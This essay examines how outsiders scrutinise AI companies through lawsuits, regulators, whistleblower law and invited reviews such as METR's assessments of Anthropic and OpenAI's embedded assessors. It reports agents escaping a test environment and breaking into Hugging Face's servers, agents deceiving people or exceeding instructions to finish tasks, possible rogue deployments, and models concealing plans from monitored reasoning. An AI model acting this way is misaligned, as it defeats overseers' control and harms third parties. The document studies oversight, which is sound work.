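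The family had a real user's conversations over several months, which few testers could get. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, the company argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' numbers could be right, because a system can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still continue a conversation it should have ended.

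Discovery could settle the claim about testing fairly directly. The relevant documents would be the test plan from before the launch date moved, the messages about moving the date, and any requests for more time.

Proof that OpenAI rushed the launch would not show whether more testing would have helped Adam Raine. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the planned tests consisted of short exchanges, several more weeks of testing might have missed this fault. A court would need evidence of what the tests covered as well as how long they lasted.

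The Raines' case is now one of many. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen new complaints against the company on October 13 and 14 alone, eight of them from state attorneys general. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that also represents the Raines, helped bring four of the others. It had already filed a dozen suits in California's state courts, which have coordinated many of them in a single proceeding. Coordination should make discovery more efficient, but it also means families may wait a long time for a finding about any one death.

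The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and they too rely heavily on what others had already disclosed. They cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which is unusual because it concerns the developer's conduct before a product reaches customers. Most of the other suits depend on someone already having been harmed, and an auditor should not have to wait for that.

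A suit can also end before the public learns much. In January 2026, Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. They did not disclose the terms. Grieving families may have good reason to settle, but a settlement usually means that no jury rules on the evidence, and documents the parties exchanged in confidence may never become public.

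### Musk v. OpenAI

Before Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reached a jury, it put an unusual amount of private material on the record. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, accused Altman and the company of betraying its original purpose by turning to profit. The exhibits included old e-mails among the founders and parts of a diary kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 Brockman wrote that he worried it would be a lie to profess commitment to the non-profit if the founders switched to a for-profit form a few months later. OpenAI complained that Musk had quoted the diary out of context, and it published longer passages in reply. Readers could then compare the two selections, which they can seldom do with a leak.

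The most revealing testimony for auditors came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, whom Musk's lawyers questioned in October 2025. In 2023 Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the independent members of OpenAI's board, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The board dismissed Altman that November and took him back within days. Sutskever testified that much of the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The memo therefore shows that a senior scientist distrusted the chief executive and told the board so, but it is much weaker evidence that each accusation was true.

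Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that Musk lost his $150 billion case in May 2026. The verdict does not make the trial exhibits false, and the jurors were not there to decide whether OpenAI had tested its models properly. The best-known exhibits concern money and control of the company, because Musk sued over those issues. They contain much less about how OpenAI trained a model or approved its release.

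Sutskever also testified that he had sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The memo survived, but a similar warning from a more careful sender might not have. Companies that expect lawsuits also have an incentive to put less in writing, and each embarrassing exhibit probably strengthens it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Regulators can sometimes demand records without a lawsuit. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

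The commission asked how each company made money from users' engagement, developed and approved its chatbot characters, and tested for harm before and after release. It also asked how companies enforced their own age limits and what they did with the personal information in conversations. These questions come closer to a developer audit than anything in New York's hiring law. An examiner with both the revenue figures and the approval records can ask whether a company kept a harmful feature because it made people stay longer.

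The public learns less from these orders than the commission does. Companies send their answers to the commission, which must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information and normally publishes only a general report. After sending similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, the commission took until September 2024 to publish its staff's report. A study of AI companies' partnerships with cloud providers was faster, running from January 2024 to January 2025. Even at that pace, the companies would probably have replaced many of the chatbots covered by the orders before a report appeared.

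Letters from individual politicians are quicker, but a company can leave things out of its answer. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on October 29, 2026. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would put the release schedule at risk. OpenAI's August 31 answer to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned these warnings.

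If the report is accurate, somebody had identified a weakness and managers had weighed it against a deadline, which suggests that the incident was more than an unforeseen technical failure. A developer audit is meant to find facts of this kind. OpenAI gave the employees' view some support on the day of the letter, when it said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The lawmakers asked for answers to eleven sets of questions by November 13, but a letter of this kind gives them no power to enforce the deadline.

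### Legal protection for staff who report

Employees are the people best placed to correct a company's account, and they have the most to lose by doing so. California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful models. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop employees disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over them, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, academic researchers or outside evaluators, so someone in Francine's position could not safely rely on this law to protect her if she named her employer to a researcher such as Wong.

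What an employee may report depends on her job, but any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to disclose a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this also covers materially false or misleading statements by the largest developers about how they manage catastrophic risks. An employee who knows that her company's published account is wrong can therefore tell the attorney general. This is an improvement on having to take the company's word, although the public might never hear about the report.

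Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can claim protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the California Labor Code's *California § 1107* (2025) defines as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident and from particular causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

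An employee who thought a chatbot's replies might lead one teenager to suicide would fall far short of this threshold unless she could point to a broken law. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about monitoring had a better case, because an attack by unsupervised agents is among the listed causes. But months before the incident, they might have struggled to show a danger of a billion dollars in damage. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot make such calculations. It notes that New York's law protects employees who report a serious danger to a single person.

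The law does more for complaints made inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel. They must also give the employee who complained monthly updates and show officers and directors the complaints and responses at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An officer or director accused in a complaint does not receive it. An auditor could use these records as a ready-made sample of objections to follow from start to finish.

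The law does not protect contractors. Lawmakers removed them from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. This is a serious gap, because companies hire contractors to attack their models and test their safety, and outside firms employ many of the people who label training data. The law does not protect the evaluators who examine a company's models either.

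The state can fine an employer that retaliates at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the law's heavier duties begin, takes in that much roughly every eleven minutes. The stronger deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can recover damages and legal fees. Once she has made an initial case, the employer must prove that it would have acted the same way without her report.

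### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, as relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation.

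OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its trust. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify them or connect them to METR. In a further statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

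The three researchers give different reasons for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's e-mail. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that Wang had permission to read the executive's e-mail for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed, and could not remove it herself. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by people. He says he consulted his managers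 and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a new model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

Later reports concerned another outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and did not work for METR. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. The article also mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about its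 secrets.

The two sides may disagree more about whether the rules allowed the researchers' actions than about what happened. The researchers accept that Balesni shared edited material with outsiders and that Wang opened a message meant for someone else. OpenAI says they broke "clear policies". The researchers say the company was still developing its policies on the investigation, and that they followed the working norms of the time. An auditor could test this by reading the policies in force in September, with their dates, and the messages in which managers approved or questioned the contacts.

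SB 53's whistleblower protections fit this dispute poorly. The House Democrats call the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers mostly describe themselves as employees who shared information because their work required it. The law protects disclosures to certain recipients, and neither METR nor Greenblatt is among them. An employee who reports her company to the attorney general therefore has clearer protection than one who answers questions from an evaluator the company invited.

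Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff may become more careful about what they tell outside examiners. The three researchers write that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though the researchers have just lost their jobs and are hardly neutral. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help honest employees and make real violations easier to prove. The disappearing messages have made this case harder to resolve, because if no copies survive, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers kept OpenAI's secrets.

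## Outside reviews of AI companies by invitation

A company can also choose to let outsiders read its records and talk to its staff, so reviewers don't have to rely on leaks or lawsuits. But the company decides what they see and often what they may publish.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook commissioned a review of this kind in May 2018, when it was under pressure over discrimination and hate speech on its platform. Laura W. Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led the audit for two years. Megan Cacace and other lawyers from the civil rights firm Relman Colfax worked with her. Murphy's report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, traces the idea for the audit to civil rights organisations and members of Congress.

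Murphy and Cacace write that Murphy spent the first six months of the audit gathering the concerns of more than 100 civil rights organisations, and that these concerns helped determine what it covered. This brought the audit closer to Nader's vertical slice than most AI audits, because people who spoke for those affected had a say in what the auditors examined. The auditors did not compare Facebook with other technology companies, so their findings can't show whether it was worse than its rivals.

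The auditors published two interim reports and then a harsh final one in July 2020. *5 key things Facebook must improve, according to civil rights audit* (Abril, 2020) reports their conclusion that Facebook had failed to protect its users from discrimination and hate. Media Matters, an advocacy group, quotes their view that some of the company's decisions over the previous year were "significant setbacks for civil rights". For example, Facebook had left up several controversial posts by President Donald Trump. With a presidential election months away, the auditors also found the company "far too reluctant to adopt strong rules" against misinformation and voter suppression.

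An outsider could have made these criticisms without Facebook's help, since anyone could read the company's published rules and see that the posts were still up. Many civil rights groups had been making similar complaints for years. The audit mainly added authority, because Facebook could not easily dismiss the judgement of examiners it had chosen.

On the day the final audit report came out, Facebook's chief operating officer called the audit independent and wrote that it had had "a profound effect" (Sandberg, 2020, *Making Progress on Civil Rights – But Still a Long Way to Go*). Facebook hired a vice president for civil rights the following January. This gave civil rights a senior advocate inside the company, but the auditors had objected mostly to decisions by executives, and those executives kept the power to make them.

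### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the company's assessment of "sabotage risk", the risk that its models might act on harmful aims of their own and contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for instance, tamper with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. It concluded that the risk from the models it had deployed by summer 2025 was very low, but not negligible.

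Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the passages it planned to remove before publication. From August 20, a small METR team could read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, and samples of data from earlier tests of Claude Opus 4. METR also got permission to ask Apollo Research what it had noticed when testing an early checkpoint of that model. A few months after METR's review appeared, Brundage and colleagues still placed the best current practice in AI at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

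METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces an "assurance checklist" that METR sent to Anthropic, listing assumptions that METR wanted to rely on but mostly could not test. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, even at earlier checkpoints. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, which would give anyone who knew that an assumption was false a chance to object.

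METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, explained the value of staff interviews in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They tell you what you're missing." Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist. The method is sensible, but the sample is far too small.

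METR made its most valuable discovery by asking a follow-up question. Anthropic's case relied partly on people being able to read Opus 4's written reasoning and spot bad intentions. But if a developer penalises a model in training for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in three of its models.

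Testing the released model could hardly have settled this, because a model with harmless aims and a model that had learned to keep quiet might write much the same reasoning. The evidence was in Anthropic's training records. Nothing suggests the company meant to mislead anyone, and it reported its own mistake. But METR would probably have relied on the wrong answer if it had not asked a second time, and it had no comparable check on many of the other answers.

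METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in places. METR noted that Opus 4 might have harmful aims that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that it might recognise tests without saying so there. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough, and much of the evidence for that came from ordinary tests of what the model could do. The training records therefore weakened one part of Anthropic's argument, but system tests supported its conclusion.

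Anthropic removed some technical details from the public report, such as how it filtered training data, and marked each removal. METR had read both versions and judged the cuts reasonable. METR's own review then had to pass a check by Anthropic under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic changed nothing. By then, the review had already become milder. An earlier draft listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some problems were dropped because Anthropic had fixed them, which is good, but readers of the final version can't see what all six significant problems were.

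METR dealt with this in its later reviews. When it examined a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, with an account of how they differed. It did the same in May for Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) recommended that people read the original review, which was less flattering.

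METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

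METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. These tests told readers more about whether the model was dangerous than the survey did. The review was more useful for judging Anthropic, which had made a weak case for a claim that was probably true and might do the same for a false one.

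### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026, was METR's own pilot project and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements behind it (Neal & Leroy, 2026). The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how the companies themselves used those models.

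METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside the companies that built them. This is a set of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

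METR judged the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about how they used agents. The agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR could measure these abilities with system tests, but only because the companies let it test models that the public could not use.

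For evidence about motives, METR collected incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions or deceived people. Some came from published reports, some from METR's own tests, and some from the companies, which had reported them to METR privately. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or excessive steps to finish them or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

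An outsider with an ordinary account could see similar behaviour in a released model, but would not learn about incidents that companies kept private. The conclusion about hiding a rogue deployment is also partly about the companies, because the same agents would be more dangerous at a company that never investigated. Testing the agents could not reveal whether a company did.

METR argues that examining a company periodically assesses this risk better than examining each model when it goes on sale. Periodic examinations could also catch problems that arise before a release. The Hugging Face incident happened in July, two months after the report was published. It may or may not fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but METR had already listed breaking out of test environments as an excess. But the report's main conclusions covered all four companies together, so a regulator could not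 use them to identify which company most needed attention.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. If that makes their models improve much faster, governments and outside researchers will have less time to react to each new one. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI had sped up this improvement at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

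The reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and figures on computing power and staff numbers. They did not ask to try the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected.

METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's successive models rose before and after October 2025. If an invented index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9. METR's actual estimate was also 1.9, but other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave quite different results:

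| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later improvement look larger.

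Outsiders could attempt part of this calculation by running benchmarks on released models, but they would have trouble telling a single jump from a lasting change in speed. Suppose the invented index stands 9 points above its old trend a year later, and only one new model is available. The index may have jumped once and then gone back to rising 10 points a year, or it may now be rising 19 points a year. Scores from several more models would help to separate the two. The difference matters because only a lasting change would keep widening the gap between the index and its old trend.

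Anthropic had not released those extra models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could have explained the recent progress as a single jump with one model, Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and they raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier published figure of about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also needed the date each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees so that it could place the model on the timeline.

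Finding the cause of the speed-up required still more internal information. Anthropic could have improved its models faster by using more computing power, without much help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to check this. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one researcher at Anthropic told METR that it was probably the largest factor.

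METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of improvement had doubled, for example, AI would have supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0. The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer.

Interviews helped to explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried many more. In informal Slack polls, staff's average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight.

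It was right to, even if the staff were accurate about their own work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project programming and the other half waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the project still takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, or about 54%. The researcher finishes about 1.85 times as fast, and the project may not lead to a better model.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators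 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording left out doubts that Anthropic had recorded privately, though it was not false. Only a reader with both versions could have noticed the omission. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

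Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe where they depended on redacted material.

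Some of the missing evidence concerns a key question, whether AI progress will accelerate further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

News reports can overstate the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, whose results are easier to grade. Neither the benchmarks nor the interviews show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at open-ended work.

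### Dependence on the host's goodwill

Shortly before METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, the company announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) calls the comparison badly mistaken, arguing that METR lacks the independence and staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor.

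METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. As Gyges notes, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. METR refuses payment, but that doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part of that standard, but it can't do this research unless Anthropic keeps supplying the data.

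The published reviews nevertheless count against the strongest form of Gyges's argument. METR reported that Anthropic had failed to support a safety claim and had miscounted a survey, and suggested that the company might have passed a warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact at least one review, METR's examination of another section of the August risk report, on harmful behaviour by the models themselves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. Facebook also let its auditors publish embarrassing criticism.

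These cases are limited evidence, because METR criticised Anthropic's arguments but agreed that the immediate risk was low. METR has not yet published a finding that Anthropic should withdraw a model or stop training one, so nobody knows how the company would respond to one. Anthropic also had little reason to suppress the estimate that research had sped up, because it supported Amodei's earlier warning that AI was increasingly building its successors. The criticism in May is better evidence of METR's independence, since Anthropic gained nothing obvious from readers learning that it had argued badly.

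The public can read only the reviews that companies agreed to and allowed reviewers to publish, and a company that expects a bad result can choose not to invite anyone. Reviewers also need employees to cooperate, and OpenAI's dismissal of its technical contact for METR may have made employees less willing to do so.

On this evidence, goodwill seems to affect what reviewers can examine and reveal more than what they conclude. A company could reduce that influence by agreeing in advance that it can't veto a review and that reviewers may disclose which requests it refused. METR's right to report redactions is a useful start, because it lets readers know that evidence is missing. But someone with no stake in the result still has to see that evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then check METR's reasoning against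 the full report without publishing details that might help Anthropic's competitors.

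## What OpenAI's embedded assessors may see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei went first, and Altman pledged "employee-like access" on September 12, after details had emerged of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled general support, without committing their companies to anything.

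Charnock and colleagues count only two earlier visits of this kind. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which evidently made being on site less useful. There was also so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

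Altman's phrase was also ambiguous, because some employees can see far more than others. A salesperson at OpenAI presumably can't open the training records. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

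The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18, makes much the same demand. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. They accept exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

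The letter has four other conditions. No AI company should own an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, and to speak directly to the board. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators need funding that would continue after such a conclusion.

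Some of the signatories, such as Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the non-profit research lab Transluce, would do this work themselves, so they had an interest in generous terms. They also had a better idea than most people of what they would need.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions. It also wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. One of its questions for them was whether the team had followed the conditions in a safety case. Because this question is about what people at OpenAI did, an assessor would have trouble answering it without talking to them or reading what they wrote at the time.

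### Four organisations, four assignments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI told each assessor it could examine. Apollo and Transluce also described their terms at some length, and their rows in the table are the fullest.

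| Assessor | Length and staff | Material open to it | Contact with employees | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | — | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; limits on using what employees say |
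| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | None, by METR's usual practice | — |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | No interviews among the listed terms | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
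| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | — | Findings as the work goes on |

The programme is substantial on paper. If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will contribute 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR put into its study of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. OpenAI also met the letter's condition about hosting several organisations, though no law required it to host any.

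Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. The team will ask whether training gives models an incentive to do this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

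Apollo has some evidence that training records matter for the first question. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, it found that models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for during reinforcement learning (training on scored answers). A tester with only the final model would miss this trend, because seeing it requires comparing several checkpoints.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the others.

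Goodfire's assignment is hardly an audit. Its researchers study what happens inside models, a field called interpretability, mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well be useful, but an examiner that helps debug a training run would later have to judge some of its own advice.

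### Results that Transluce can't publish

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's, so Steinhardt's organisation accepted less in November than the letter he signed in September had demanded.

Transluce is allowed to test at least one internal-only model, but the agreement forbids it from publishing any results about such models. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If an assessor under these terms had noticed beforehand that such a model tended to break out of its test environment, the assessor could have warned the committee but not the public.

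OpenAI has a reason to keep results about unreleased models from competitors, who could use them to learn what it plans to sell. A narrower rule would probably protect it just as well. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May drew on tests of internal models at four companies and published conclusions about all of them together. OpenAI could have let Transluce report, for instance, that one of OpenAI's tests failed to catch deception in an unreleased model, without naming the model or describing what else it could do.

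The restriction limits this assessment less than it might limit others, because Transluce is mainly judging OpenAI's tests, and a test that misses deception in a released model will often miss it in an internal one too. Readers still will not learn about faults that appear only in the newest models.

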